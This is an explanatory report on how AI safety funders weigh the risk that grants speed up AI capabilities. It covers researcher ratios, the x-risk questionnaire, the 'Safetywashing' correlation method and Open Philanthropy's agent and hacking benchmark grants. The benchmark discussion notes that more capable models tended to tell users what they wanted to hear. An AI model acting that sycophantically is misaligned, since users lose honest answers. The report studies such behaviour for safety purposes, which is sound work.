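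The assumed headcounts are round numbers of roughly the right size. A rough count from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work found about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety in 2025, some 600 of them in technical research. The research company Digital Science counted 30,000 active AI researchers in China, according to Information Today. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that this is more than in the US, Britain and Europe combined, so the total for all these places is between 30,000 and 60,000. The total depends heavily on who counts as an AI researcher, though. zhangxinyue (2025) reported on the Chinese technology site TMTPost that China alone had 52,000 in 2024. Many people in either count probably do nothing to advance the most capable models.

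Two other sources give a ratio directly. Georgetown University researchers found that 2% of AI research was about safety, or one safety paper for every 49 others, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. They used a broad definition of safety and mostly older papers. The gap looks smaller at the leading companies. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai identified 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. That is about 28 other employees for each safety employee, which would lower the result from 500 to about 280. Three of the companies said the safety count was too low but gave no figures of their own. The non-safety employees also include salespeople and lawyers.

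These percentages do not yet show whether the extra researcher-year is worth having. If every grant's effects are fully counterfactual, the extra year does net harm only if 1% more capabilities work is over 500 times as bad as 1% more safety work is good. Hardly anyone would say they believed that, but 1% of capabilities work is 500 researcher-years, while 1% of safety work is only 10. The break-even point is therefore a year of capabilities research doing ten times as much harm as a year of safety research does good. Someone who thinks that most safety research achieves very little could easily believe this.

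The headcounts therefore make the margin look larger than it is. They cancel out when the grantmaker compares one researcher with another, which leaves only the manager's guess of ten. That guess was about research with an incidental link to capabilities, so it applies less well to the office-work test than to a study of why a model lies. Measuring how well agents do paid work is very close to what an agent developer would do anyway. If the test helped developers as much as deliberate capabilities research does, the multiplier would be one instead of ten, and the project would do net harm whenever a year of capabilities work did more harm than a year of safety work did good.

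### What an average leaves out

A tenfold multiplier may fit a typical project but poorly estimate the average, because a few projects can account for most of the acceleration. The manager treated RLHF as an exception, but its effect is large enough to change the result.

If 50,000 researchers produce a year's progress in a year, three days of progress take about 410 researcher-years. The 1,000 safety researchers in the example together add only 100 researcher-years of capabilities work annually. A project that brought powerful AI forward by three days, in line with Christiano's guess of a few days for his own work, would therefore advance capabilities as much as the whole safety field's side effects do in four years. Bringing it forward by four weeks, the low end of what Habryka's figures imply for RLHF, would equal 38 years of those side effects.

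The table shows what happens if one safety researcher-year in 1,000 leads to a result on that scale. Nobody has measured the actual frequency, so this figure is an assumption for illustration.

| Rare large effect | Capabilities researcher-years added per safety researcher-year | Percentage gain for safety ÷ percentage gain for capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 500 |
| One in 1,000 speeds up AI by three days | 0.5 | about 100 |
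| One in 1,000 speeds up AI by four weeks | 3.9 | about 13 |

In the last row, hiring a safety researcher adds almost four times as much work to capabilities as to safety. A fair calculation would also include rare successes on the safety side, which might be just as large. Still, asking whether a particular project could have one of these rare, large effects is more useful than refining the estimate for a typical project. A new training method that works on any model deserves much more of a reviewer's time than another study of one model's mistakes.

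### Improving the ratio or avoiding acceleration

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose two rules that do not require anyone to quantify the harm of acceleration. The more permissive rule is to improve the ratio of safety to capabilities, and the stricter one is to avoid capability externalities altogether. A training method that cut a model's false statements by a third and also made it slightly better at mathematics would probably pass the first rule but would fail the second.

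Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety researchers should avoid advancing capabilities, because capabilities will advance anyway and bring some safety improvements with them. They think researchers should work on safety improvements that would not have come by default. For example, training a model on which answers people prefer tends to make it more intelligent, because people prefer smarter models. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest teaching it about lasting human values instead, such as friendship and knowledge.

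They also answer the argument that a well-meaning organisation must advance capabilities to stay ahead of less careful rivals. They doubt that any organisation can reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. Even if one could, they think putting the same resources into safety research might reduce risk more.

The ratio rule has a weakness when a funder applies it to a whole field instead of a single model. If 1,000 researcher-years go into safety and 50,000 into capabilities, the ratio is 2%. A project that added one researcher-year to safety and 40 to capabilities would raise it slightly, to 2.0004%. The project would pass the rule, although few people worried about acceleration would want to fund it. Because the starting ratio is so low, a funder also needs a minimum exchange rate, such as ten units of safety work for each unit of capabilities work.

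One critic argued that refusing any safety work that improves capabilities would mean giving up realistic approaches, most clearly robustness and RLHF, in return for small delays. The critic thought the loss would far outweigh the benefit. Linch Zhang thought the Long-Term Future Fund was more careful about capabilities than most comparable funders. But the fund was also trying to do as much good as possible, and he thought a donor with good judgement who cared only about avoiding acceleration could do better on that one measure.

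At least one researcher who had doubts about the broad rule accepts a narrower one, which is that researchers should not build larger models sooner just to study their safety problems. They would instead study what they can at the current scale and prepare for more capable models as they appear. The narrower rule applies to projects that deliberately raise capabilities, which are likely to cause the most acceleration.

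For most grants, the ratio rule with a minimum exchange rate seems better, because the avoidance rule would reject useful work over trivial side effects. The avoidance rule makes more sense when nobody can put an upper limit on how much a project would speed up AI capabilities, as with a training method that every AI company could adopt. A mistake on such a grant could outweigh the good from many others.

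### When screening pays

Any screening process takes reviewers' time and will sometimes stop a good project. Someone from Manifund doubted that the platform should spend much on the problem of adverse selection, where a project that one funder rejected for good reason gets funded by another that does not know the reason. This problem is closely related to the unilateralist's curse.

The Manifund commenter compared early grants to the first investments in a start-up, where an investor can accept 99 failures to avoid missing the next Facebook. The commenter added that the best projects often look unimpressive at first, and gave the example of the forecasting site Manifold, which the start-up programme Y Combinator had turned down and Scott Alexander's grants programme had supported.

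Another participant objected that an investor who puts $50,000 into a start-up can't lose more than $50,000, whereas a failed grant can do harm that far exceeds the size of the grant, because the funder cares about what happens to everyone else. The participant's examples were a grantee who campaigns so aggressively that people turn against the cause, and one who publishes dangerous information. Speeding up AI is another harm that could far exceed the size of the grant. The investor's loss is limited partly because the investor doesn't count harm to outsiders, which even a successful start-up can cause without reducing the investor's return.

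The Manifund commenter accepted that the difference was real but was not sure it should carry much weight. The commenter replied that this depended on how common and how large the good and bad results were, and illustrated the point with two imaginary sets of 100 projects. In the first set, one project scores +1000, four score −100 and the rest score about zero. In the second, two projects score +1000 and three score −1000. The commenter thought careful filtering mattered much more in the second set.

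Suppose a screen stops half of the harm but also loses a fifth of the benefit:

| Results per 100 projects | Total without a screen | Total with the screen |
|---|---|---|
| One at +1000, four at −100 | 1000 − 400 = +600 | 800 − 200 = +600 |
| Two at +1000, three at −1000 | 2000 − 3000 = −1000 | 1600 − 1500 = +100 |

In the first set, the screen doesn't change the total, so it wastes the reviewers' time. In the second set, the screen turns a portfolio that is worse than making no grants into a slightly useful one.

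This screen breaks even when the total harm is 40% of the total benefit, as in the first set, because the half of the harm it stops then equals the fifth of the benefit it loses. A more accurate screen would be worth using at lower levels of harm. If it stopped half of the harm and lost only a tenth of the benefit, it would break even at 20% and raise the first set's total from 600 to 700. A funder can therefore gain as much from better reviewers as from stricter rules.

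The commenter's intuition was that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm. That may be true of forecasting websites, which rarely endanger anyone, but it is harder to assume for AI safety research if RLHF did even a fraction of the harm Habryka attributes to it.

### How confident a funder can be

Zhang doubted that anyone trying to improve the long-term future could find actions with more than a 60% or 70% chance of doing more good than harm. He warned readers not to take his exact numbers seriously. He thought he might go as high as 90% after ten years of thinking about it, and that almost any figure between 50% and 90% was defensible. Someone willing to give up over 99.9% of the expected benefit might reach greater certainty, but he thought even that would be difficult.

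His reason was that a grant usually has to succeed at many steps. A study of one fault in language models, for example, might help only if it leads to a fix, an AI company uses the fix, and the fix advances safety more than it advances capabilities. Even if each step is plausible, it may be doubtful that all of them will succeed.

A grant can be a good bet even if its chance of success is low. A grant with a 60% chance of +10 and a 40% chance of −5 has an expected value of +4. Another participant suggested that many people in the field reason this way, and are confident that their work is worthwhile on average but not that it will turn out well.

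Zhang compared a funder's grants to tosses of slightly biased coins. If a funder makes 100 independent grants, each with a 60% chance of one unit of good and a 40% chance of one unit of harm, the total has about a 97% chance of being positive. He gave several reasons why real grants differ from this, including that one terrible grant can wipe out the benefit of all the good ones and that a person or fund may make too few important bets for luck to even out.

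His other concern was that errors are correlated, because a funder's grants often rest on the same beliefs. Suppose a funder's view of how AI will develop has a 70% chance of being right, and each grant has a 75% chance of doing good if the view is right and a 25% chance if it is wrong. A single grant still has a 60% chance of doing good overall. But the chance that 100 grants do good in total falls from 97% to 70%, and making more grants of the same kind would not raise it.

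Zhang's example was money spent on bringing people into AI safety. Such grants can help in many different ways, but if the funder is wrong about a few important things, almost all of the grants might advance capabilities more than safety. He thought the grants' outcomes were highly but far from completely correlated. Funders could reduce this correlation by giving some of their money to people who disagree with them about how AI will develop. The Long-Term Future Fund did a little of this. Habryka recommended a $220,000 grant to the alignment researcher Alexander Turner despite disagreeing with his research direction, partly because Turner's earlier results had shown Habryka that he was at least partly wrong about it.

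### The missing record of harmful grants

A funder could replace many of these guesses with evidence if it knew how its past grants had turned out. The Long-Term Future Fund was still working on this in 2023, and Zhang admitted that it could not name its ten worst grants.

The fund published a database of grants and explained many of its decisions, so outsiders could check some of its choices. But between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees, whose grants totaled $1.41 million, asked it not to publish reports on their grants. Payout reports also mostly explain why a manager expected a grant to work, so they are of limited use for finding out whether it did harm. The fund was also planning to review past grants, with outside evaluators where possible, starting with those that paid people to learn new skills.

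A grant's value can be hard to judge even in hindsight. In 2022, Zhang recommended $200,000 for Manifold, mainly as an investment in its founders. He was unsure about the grant at the time and later felt very good about it. By June 2023 he was more confused about its total value, partly because money had become scarcer and the same $200,000 could have paid for something more important, though he was still broadly glad that Manifold existed. A paper that may have helped an AI company in private will be even harder to value than a website that many people visibly use.

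Even an imperfect record would help a funder choose between the two sets of projects in the Manifund example. Their rates of harm are similar, at 4% and 3%, so the important difference is whether a typical bad project scores −100 or −1000. At those rates, about 25 to 33 of the fund's roughly 820 grants would be harmful. For most of these, reviewers could probably tell whether the harm was a nuisance or a serious setback, but they might miss the rare case that matters most.

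The fund raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022. By its own ratings, the new standard would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. Following up those grants would test the screening directly, by showing how much benefit a stricter fund would have lost and how much harm it would have prevented.

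## Measuring safety progress separately from general capability

Even without a record of past harms, a funder can examine a project before paying for it. It can ask the researchers a fixed set of questions about side effects, or measure whether a proposed safety test mostly tracks how capable a model is. Hendrycks and Mazeika helped develop both tools.

### A questionnaire for researchers

Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 paper ends with an "x-risk sheet" ("x-risk" is short for "existential risk") that researchers fill in about their own work. Eight of its 15 items cover the work's long-term effect on safety, six cover the balance between safety and capabilities, and the last is a space for noting doubts. The table gives illustrative answers to the six balance items for the office-work test.

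| Item | What researchers have to answer | The office-work test |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities? | It warns regulators how much work AI can take over |
| Red teaming | How could it speed up capabilities or bring on existential risks? | Developers could train agents to score higher |
| General tasks | Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers already work on? | Yes, office agents |
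| General goals | Does it help research on goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency or following clear instructions? | Yes, planning and following instructions |
| Correlation with general aptitude | Do general intelligence or education strongly predict how well people do? | Probably |
| Safety via capabilities | Does it advance safety along with, or by means of, other capabilities? | Not directly |

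A simple way to satisfy the overview item is to argue that the work improves safety and has no appreciable capability externalities. For the red-teaming item, researchers then argue against their own case. The aptitude item draws on human performance because a more intelligent model will probably do better at a task that better-educated people do well. The last item reflects the view that safety researchers already have plenty to study without advancing capabilities first.

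Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single answer determines whether a piece of work reduces existential risk. Three of the four yes-or-no items count against the office-work test. From these, a reviewer can conclude that acceleration is a serious concern but can't tell how large the acceleration would be.

On the other hand, a method does badly on the competitive pressure item in the first part of the sheet if it greatly reduces capability or costs a lot of money, because companies probably won't use it unless regulation forces them to. For example, adversarial training, which trains image models on deliberately altered pictures, makes them harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures, and it costs more. Hendrycks and Mazeika count it as an improvement in the balance between safety and capabilities, but they also note that most image classifiers in real use are not trained this way.

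### How researchers have answered it

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) presents a way to find mistakes in AI systems when nobody knows the right answer, by comparing a system's answers with each other. For example, rotating the board doesn't change the value of a chess position without pawns or castling, yet a chess engine that plays far better than any human sometimes changed its estimate drastically. Under the overview item, the researchers wrote, "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper." Under red teaming, they accepted that later work on passing such checks might improve capabilities, but they thought this was true of all research on evaluation and not especially likely in their case.

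The rest of their paper suggests that answer is too reassuring. Giving the chess engine eight times as much search cut its failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, so consistency improved along with playing strength. An appendix includes prompts meant to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more consistent when they forecast events. The checks also don't require known correct answers, so a developer could generate them in large numbers and train on them. Fluri and colleagues kept their own proposals for better models out of the main argument, but they released their code and could not control how readers would use it.

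*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the people who judge a model's behaviour are experts in different things. The experiments used four artificial judges in two simulated control tasks. Choosing the most expert judge for each comparison, rather than a random one, raised the average final reward from 396 to 756 in a pole-balancing task and from 259 to 890 in a walking task. Real judges' expertise is not known in advance, so the experiments mostly show how much a method for finding the right judge could improve results.

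On the sheet, they wrote that better reward models might lead to more capable systems and hasten existential risk, and that RLHF might let people with less specialist knowledge train advanced AI for harmful purposes. Under general goals, they listed helpfulness, research and decision-making as abilities the work might improve. They expected progress on reward modelling to reduce existential risk overall but said they were uncertain. They thought the details of this project would probably not change the mind of a reader with strong opinions about RLHF.

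Hendrycks and Mazeika also filled in the sheet for five existing papers, including some of their own. One of these introduced Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games that test whether agents behave morally. To run the experiments faster, the team had modified a popular software library to generate text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledged in the sheet that this contributes to general capabilities research, but they left the general-goals box empty because other tools already gave similar speed-ups. For two more papers, they also named a possible route to better capabilities and explained why they left the box empty.

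Their reasons may well be right, but a reviewer who only counted ticks would miss all three routes. The item calls for a yes or no on whether the work helps capabilities research, but they answered whether it helps enough to matter. If the people who wrote the questionnaire read the item that way, applicants seeking funding will too.

The sheet works worst for projects without a method or a measurement. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (Hou and Green, 2023) proposes thinking about AI and human values at the level of individuals, organisations, nations and the world. Its red-teaming answer was that the framework helps AI capabilities only in the way any comprehensive model of society might. That is plausible, but a reviewer has no way to check it.

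Self-report is still useful because researchers know details that outsiders don't. Few reviewers of a project on moral behaviour in games, for example, would have thought to ask about faster text generation. But researchers wrote these sheets for publication, whereas an applicant who admits to a risk may lose a grant. A funder that scored the answers would have penalised Daniels-Koch and Freedman for their candour and rewarded Fluri and colleagues for a claim that their own results weaken. A funder would do better to discuss the red-teaming answer with the applicant, and to ask a second person who knows the field to fill in the same six items without seeing the applicant's answers.

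### A score for general capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wanted researchers with a new method to report how much it improves a safety measure and how much it changes a measure of general ability, such as accuracy on a standard image test. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to the safety measures themselves. If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models become more capable, a developer can train a larger model and present the result as safety progress. Ren and colleagues also argue that grant applications contribute to the problem, because researchers have reason to describe ordinary capabilities work as safety work when a safety funder is paying.

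Their test has five steps:

1. They collected the scores of many models on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They analysed 26 chat models, which had extra training to follow instructions, separately from 27 base models, which had not.
2. They put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's average score and dividing by its standard deviation. A model with a result of 1 is one standard deviation better than average.
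3. They used principal component analysis to find the 12 weights that make the weighted total differ as much as possible between models. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or larger weights would always win.) This set of weights is the first principal component, and a model's weighted total is its capabilities score.
4. They ran the safety benchmark on the same models and reversed the scale where necessary, so that a higher score always meant a safer model.
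5. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by safety score and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

In symbols, if z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's results after step 2 and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights, then

capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

A single number can summarize 12 benchmarks because models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. The first principal component captured 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models. If all 12 weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. The chat models' actual scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 to 4.85 for the largest Mixtral model, from the French company Mistral. Scores are relative to the models in the set, so adding new models would change them all.

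The agreement in step 5 is a Spearman correlation. When no two models tie, its formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other and around 0 when they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues report it as a percentage and treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other among chat models.

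As a check, they also correlated safety scores with the computation used in training, which they estimated for most models as 6 × parameters × words or word pieces of training text. These correlations were usually close to those with the capabilities score. Among chat models, for example, MT-Bench, which tests how well answers match human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7% with the capabilities score and 79.8% with computation.

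### What the 2024 results showed

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general capability. The table shows selected correlations between the benchmarks and the capabilities score, in per cent.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long passages | 88.8 | 90.5 |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2 | 70.3 |
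| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 | 69.7 |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 78.7 | 64.2 |
| Discrim-Eval | treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2 | 14.1 |
| RuLES Red Team | keeping to rules when a user tries to get round them | 16.1 | 0.0 |
| BBQ Ambiguous | avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −37.3 | 30.8 |
| Human jailbreaks | resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4 | −79.2 |
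| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8 | −65.6 |
| WMDP biosecurity | lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5 | −92.5 |

Researchers use QuALITY in experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, but it ranked models almost exactly as a capability benchmark would. The team also tested ETHICS, which team member Hendrycks helped create. More capable models did better on ETHICS but were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. ETHICS measures whether a model can recognise a moral problem, which takes knowledge, while the sycophancy test measures how a model tends to behave. Ren and colleagues suggest that this difference between knowledge and behaviour may explain the results, but they warn against using it in place of measurement.

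Ren and colleagues distrust arguments that a safety property is distinct from general capability, because similar arguments can support benchmarks with very different results. Researchers defend all tests of resistance to deliberate attacks on the grounds that being hard to fool is different from being intelligent. Yet among chat models, scores on ANLI, an older test, had an 81.5% correlation with general capability, compared with −28.4% for a newer automated attack called GCG. Ren and colleagues conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to machine learning safety research. Their data support the narrower claim that such arguments are a poor way to predict these correlations, since a problem that theorists worry about may be real even if no benchmark measures it well.

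How a benchmark is scored can matter as much as what it tests. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a popular measure on which lower is better, adds a second term to the calibration error. For these models, that term is p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers, so the first model scores 0.09 and the second 0.24. The more accurate model therefore looks better calibrated. In chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When Ren and colleagues measured calibration error alone, the correlation fell to 20.1%. A funder could therefore sometimes fix a weak proposal by asking for a different measure.

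The correlations are less precise than their decimals suggest. If the 26 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Discrim-Eval's 33.2% would run from roughly −8% to 64%, which is consistent with no relationship or a fairly strong one. But the models are not fully independent, since eight of the 26 chat models are different sizes of Qwen 1.5. Ren and colleagues say that using base models generally makes little difference, but the jailbreak correlation is much more negative for base models, and the BBQ Ambiguous correlation changes sign. A strong correlation that appears in both chat and base models, as for QuALITY or WMDP, is much more trustworthy than a weak one that appears in only one group.

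### Reading a proposed benchmark

Suppose the applicants behind the office-work test run a pilot on six models. They record how many tasks each model completes and how often it tells the user when it has failed a task. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | Capabilities score | Tasks completed | Failures reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 12% | 70% |
| B | −2 | 20% | 55% |
| C | −1 | 31% | 80% |
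| D | 1 | 28% | 62% |
| E | 2 | 45% | 75% |
| F | 4 | 60% | 58% |

For completed tasks, only C and D are out of order, by one place each. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12 ÷ 210 = 0.94. For reported failures, the squared differences add up to 36, so ρ = 1 − 216 ÷ 210 = −0.03.

The funder should reject any claim by the applicants that a higher completion rate means safer AI, because a bigger model would score higher without any safety work. But the score's strong correlation with general capability is not a problem if the applicants want to show regulators what AI can do, because regulators need a score that rises with real ability.

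The applicants could also reverse the scale, so that agents scored as safer when they completed fewer tasks. The correlation would become −0.94, and the test would look like WMDP, in which a lack of dangerous knowledge counts as safe. But the tasks would be the same, and a developer could use them just as easily to train a better agent. Reviewers should therefore check what a test contains before taking a negative correlation as reassuring.

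The failure-reporting measure looks more promising as safety work. In this pilot, more capable agents are no better at admitting failure, so waiting for the next generation of models may not help. However, random noise would also have a correlation near zero with capability, and as Ren and colleagues say, a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. The funder would want to know whether each agent scores similarly on new tasks, and whether people who read the transcripts agree about which failures the agent reported.

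Six models are also too few. At the usual 5% significance level, a correlation among six models has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, compared with about 0.39 among 26. Because the calculation uses only ranks, it also ignores the size of the differences. If the completion rates ran from 40% to 42% in perfect order, ρ would be 1 even though capability made almost no practical difference. A plot of the two scores would show this.

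### Using a correlation to judge a project

A high correlation with general capability mainly lowers a funder's estimate of a project's safety benefit, because a grant has less counterfactual impact if better models will solve the problem anyway. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to move to problems that will persist as models grow. A high correlation doesn't mean that the project speeds up capabilities. A team could reduce a model's false statements without making it better at anything else, and the correlation between truthfulness and capability across other models would not change much.

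The correlation may also reflect a poor benchmark rather than an easy problem. MT-Bench uses 80 conversations to judge whether models give helpful answers, so it may miss the rare failures that worry safety researchers. Ren and colleagues accept that if such failures persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks do not capture them. In that case, a funder should pay for a better test before concluding that alignment will improve without dedicated work.

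To judge a training method, the funder needs measurements of the same model with and without it. Suppose that, across existing models, each extra point on the capabilities score comes with three extra points on a truthfulness test. If a method raises capability by one point and truthfulness by eight, the truthfulness gain is five points more than the trend predicts. A method that raises capability by two points and truthfulness by six only matches the trend. A rule against any capability gain would still reject the first method.

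Such comparisons work only if researchers keep making them. In earlier research on whether image models cope with blurred or distorted pictures, scientists proposed measures that corrected for general ability, but later work returned to measures that did not. The BBQ bias test includes a version of its ambiguous questions with the missing facts filled in, for comparison. That version had a 76.8% correlation with capability among chat models, and according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind still reported it as a safety result. A grantee can promise to use a benchmark properly but cannot promise that others will, which is a good reason to build the correction into the score.

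Research on a safety property can speed up AI by making products easier to release, even if that property has a low or negative correlation with general capability. Resistance to jailbreaks did not improve with capability in the 2024 results, so research on it would pass the test. But if a company is holding back a model because users can easily misuse it, Critch's argument about reliability applies to this research too. A reviewer could catch this only through the red-teaming item on the questionnaire.

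Correlations also change as models change. Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI may have measured something distinct in earlier models and later became almost another capability benchmark. Successful safety research can also raise a correlation, so a rise could be a sign that earlier grants worked. If every developer adopts a defence that works better in larger models, robustness starts to rise with capability, and funders can move their money elsewhere.

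The 2024 figures come from open models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, and are now too old to guide decisions about particular benchmarks. Ren and colleagues left closed models out of the main analysis for technical reasons and scored only one, OpenAI's GPT-4o, separately. It was already far ahead of the open models, with 100% on one of the 12 capability benchmarks and 95.8% on another. Benchmarks with scores this close to the maximum cannot distinguish between the strongest models of 2026, so a funder using the method needs to start with harder capability benchmarks and current models.

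The method doesn't help with some projects. Ren and colleagues left out transparency, anomaly detection and hidden backdoors in models because those areas lacked well-established benchmarks. A reviewer of the research on induction heads would have had no safety score to correlate. Someone filling in the questionnaire would have noticed the risk only if they had thought of researchers trying to build a rival to the transformer.

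## Screening rules and grant conditions in calls for proposals

Questionnaires and correlations help a funder judge a project after it has been proposed. In a call for proposals, a funder can act earlier by stating what it will not fund and what conditions grantees must accept. In calls since 2023, some funders have ruled out certain kinds of work or explained why they expect little harm, while others have not mentioned acceleration at all.

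### Open Philanthropy's agent benchmarks

In November 2023, Open Philanthropy announced a benchmark programme to measure how close AI agents were to doing difficult real-world work (Ajeya Cotra, *Two New Requests for Proposals*, 2023). Experts disagreed about whether agents would soon outperform people at almost every job, and existing tests could not settle the question. In one forecasting tournament that Open Philanthropy cited, sceptical and worried experts made the same predictions about scores on two popular tests, so the scores could not show which side was right.

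Open Philanthropy wanted tests that would give early warning of agents able to replace people in common professions, cause destruction on a huge scale or greatly speed up research, especially AI research. It looked for three main properties:

- *Construct validity* means that a high score reflects real ability. Open Philanthropy preferred tasks from actual professions and set a higher bar for games, because skill at chess says little about skill at office work.
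- *Consequential tasks* are ones that would matter a great deal if an agent could do them. The hardest should take a human expert at least a few hours. An extreme suggestion, from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, was to tell an agent to make a million dollars.
- A *continuous scale* lets scores rise gradually as agents improve, for example by giving partial credit for unfinished work.

Realism also makes a test more useful for training, and so does partial credit, because it lets a training algorithm distinguish near misses from other failures. For the sake of realism, Open Philanthropy was willing to accept tests that need human judges, have only 10 or 20 tasks, or cost hundreds or thousands of dollars per task to run. These drawbacks also give some protection against acceleration. Training usually takes many attempts, and 10,000 attempts at $500 each would cost $5 million.

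The programme offered $300,000 to $3 million for projects lasting six months to two years. It excluded projects that mainly aimed to design better agents and try them out on existing tests.

The exclusion could not be absolute, because every grantee had to test at least one agent on the new benchmark. A weak agent would fail tasks that a better one could do, making the results falsely reassuring. Grantees therefore had a reason to improve their agents, and Open Philanthropy accepted that some would. Max Nadeau of Open Philanthropy said in a webinar for applicants that he expected most of the effort to go into measurement.

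Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the benchmarks it planned to fund might speed up dangerous AI, but judged that the benefits outweighed the risk. Cotra had surveyed about 30 AI safety researchers on the question. The webinar's slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, mention that grantees could reduce the risk in some cases by not releasing a benchmark. The presenter personally thought that most benchmarks would do more good, by building agreement about capabilities and improving governance, than harm by speeding up AI. Keeping a benchmark private would make that agreement harder to reach, though, because sceptics may want to see the tasks before they trust the scores.

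Open Philanthropy also opened a companion call for studies of how language models affect the world. Cotra's examples included randomised trials of whether AI makes workers more productive and polls about how people use it. A poll gives developers almost nothing to train on, so such studies can inform regulators with much less risk of speeding up capabilities. But they give little warning of abilities that no product has yet, and the benchmarks were meant to provide that warning.

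### The complaint about two grants

Open Philanthropy had given out $25 million by the time it closed the benchmark call in July 2024. Two weeks earlier, the forum user defun (2024) had questioned two of the grants in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, pointing out that the recipients were professors who were developing agents themselves.

One grant gave Princeton University $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark. The project's leader, Karthik Narasimhan, described his research goal as building intelligent agents. The other gave Carnegie Mellon University $547,452 for a benchmark of web-based tasks drawn from the work of software engineers, managers and accountants. This benchmark is very close to the office-work test. The project's leader, Graham Neubig, had co-founded All Hands AI, a company that was developing an open-source programming agent called OpenDevin.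 The two grants made up about 6% of the programme's spending.

Neither grant clearly broke Open Philanthropy's rule. The rule excluded projects that aimed to build better agents, while defun objected to funding people who build agents in their other work.

Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that a funder can do good by paying for the useful part of someone's work even if another part is harmful. He saw a danger that the grant would subsidise the harmful part, or that someone who does harmful work might also have poor judgement about useful work. He thought this mattered less for benchmarks because a funder can easily tell whether the grantee has built a good one. He also thought "advancing capabilities" was too crude a category because it covers some of the best and some of the worst work people could be doing.

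His main argument was that a new benchmark would add little for developers, because he expected them to use it in place of others that would serve them about as well. But he thought a good benchmark would give people trying to understand what AI can do something they didn't already have. The office-work test came out ahead in the earlier worked example for the same reason.

But Open Philanthropy had justified the programme by arguing that almost no existing benchmark measured such advanced abilities. If that was true, developers also lacked good benchmarks, unless they had built their own privately. Cotton-Barratt's argument is therefore weaker for more unusual benchmarks.

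Cotton-Barratt was mildly sceptical of the grants for another reason: he expected most such projects to be underwhelming. He thought the sums looked high at first but were fairly normal for academic research. For comparison, Epoch AI, a research organisation, was offering about $100,000 for six months' work leading a mathematics benchmark. If a benchmark costs much less than the grant, the rest of the money may support the team's other work.

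Another participant thought the Carnegie Mellon grant seemed to be funding OpenDevin directly and asked for more transparency. The grant's stated purpose was the benchmark. The participant would be right only if the team had used the money to improve OpenDevin, for example while preparing it as one of the agents to be tested, and the stated purpose does not rule that out.

### What happened to the benchmarks

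Open Philanthropy also put at least $5.8 million into tests of language models' hacking abilities. A Stanford team received $2,937,000 (*Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark*), a New York University team received $2,077,350 (*New York University LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*), and a project led by Daniel Kang received $800,000 (*University of Illinois Foundation LLM Hacking Benchmarks*).

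In its 2025 call for capability evaluations, Coefficient Giving reported that the British and American AI safety institutes had run two of the programme's benchmarks on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the models were released. One was Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the hardest of which take people days. The other was LAB-Bench, which tests research skills such as designing scientific protocols and reading tables. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet already matched or beat people in two of LAB-Bench's five categories.

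Nobody outside the AI companies can tell whether developers trained towards these benchmarks, because companies rarely publish enough about their training data and scores also rise when models improve for other reasons. Evidence of benefit is also easier to find than evidence of harm, because government testers publish reports on the models they test, while developers have no reason to announce that they trained on a benchmark.

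When a funder renews a grant, it can ask who is using the results and whether any AI company has requested the tasks. In April 2025, Kang received a further $265,000 over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks* (2025). His first grant was more than a year old by then, so a funder could have asked both questions about that work.

### A narrower call for dangerous abilities

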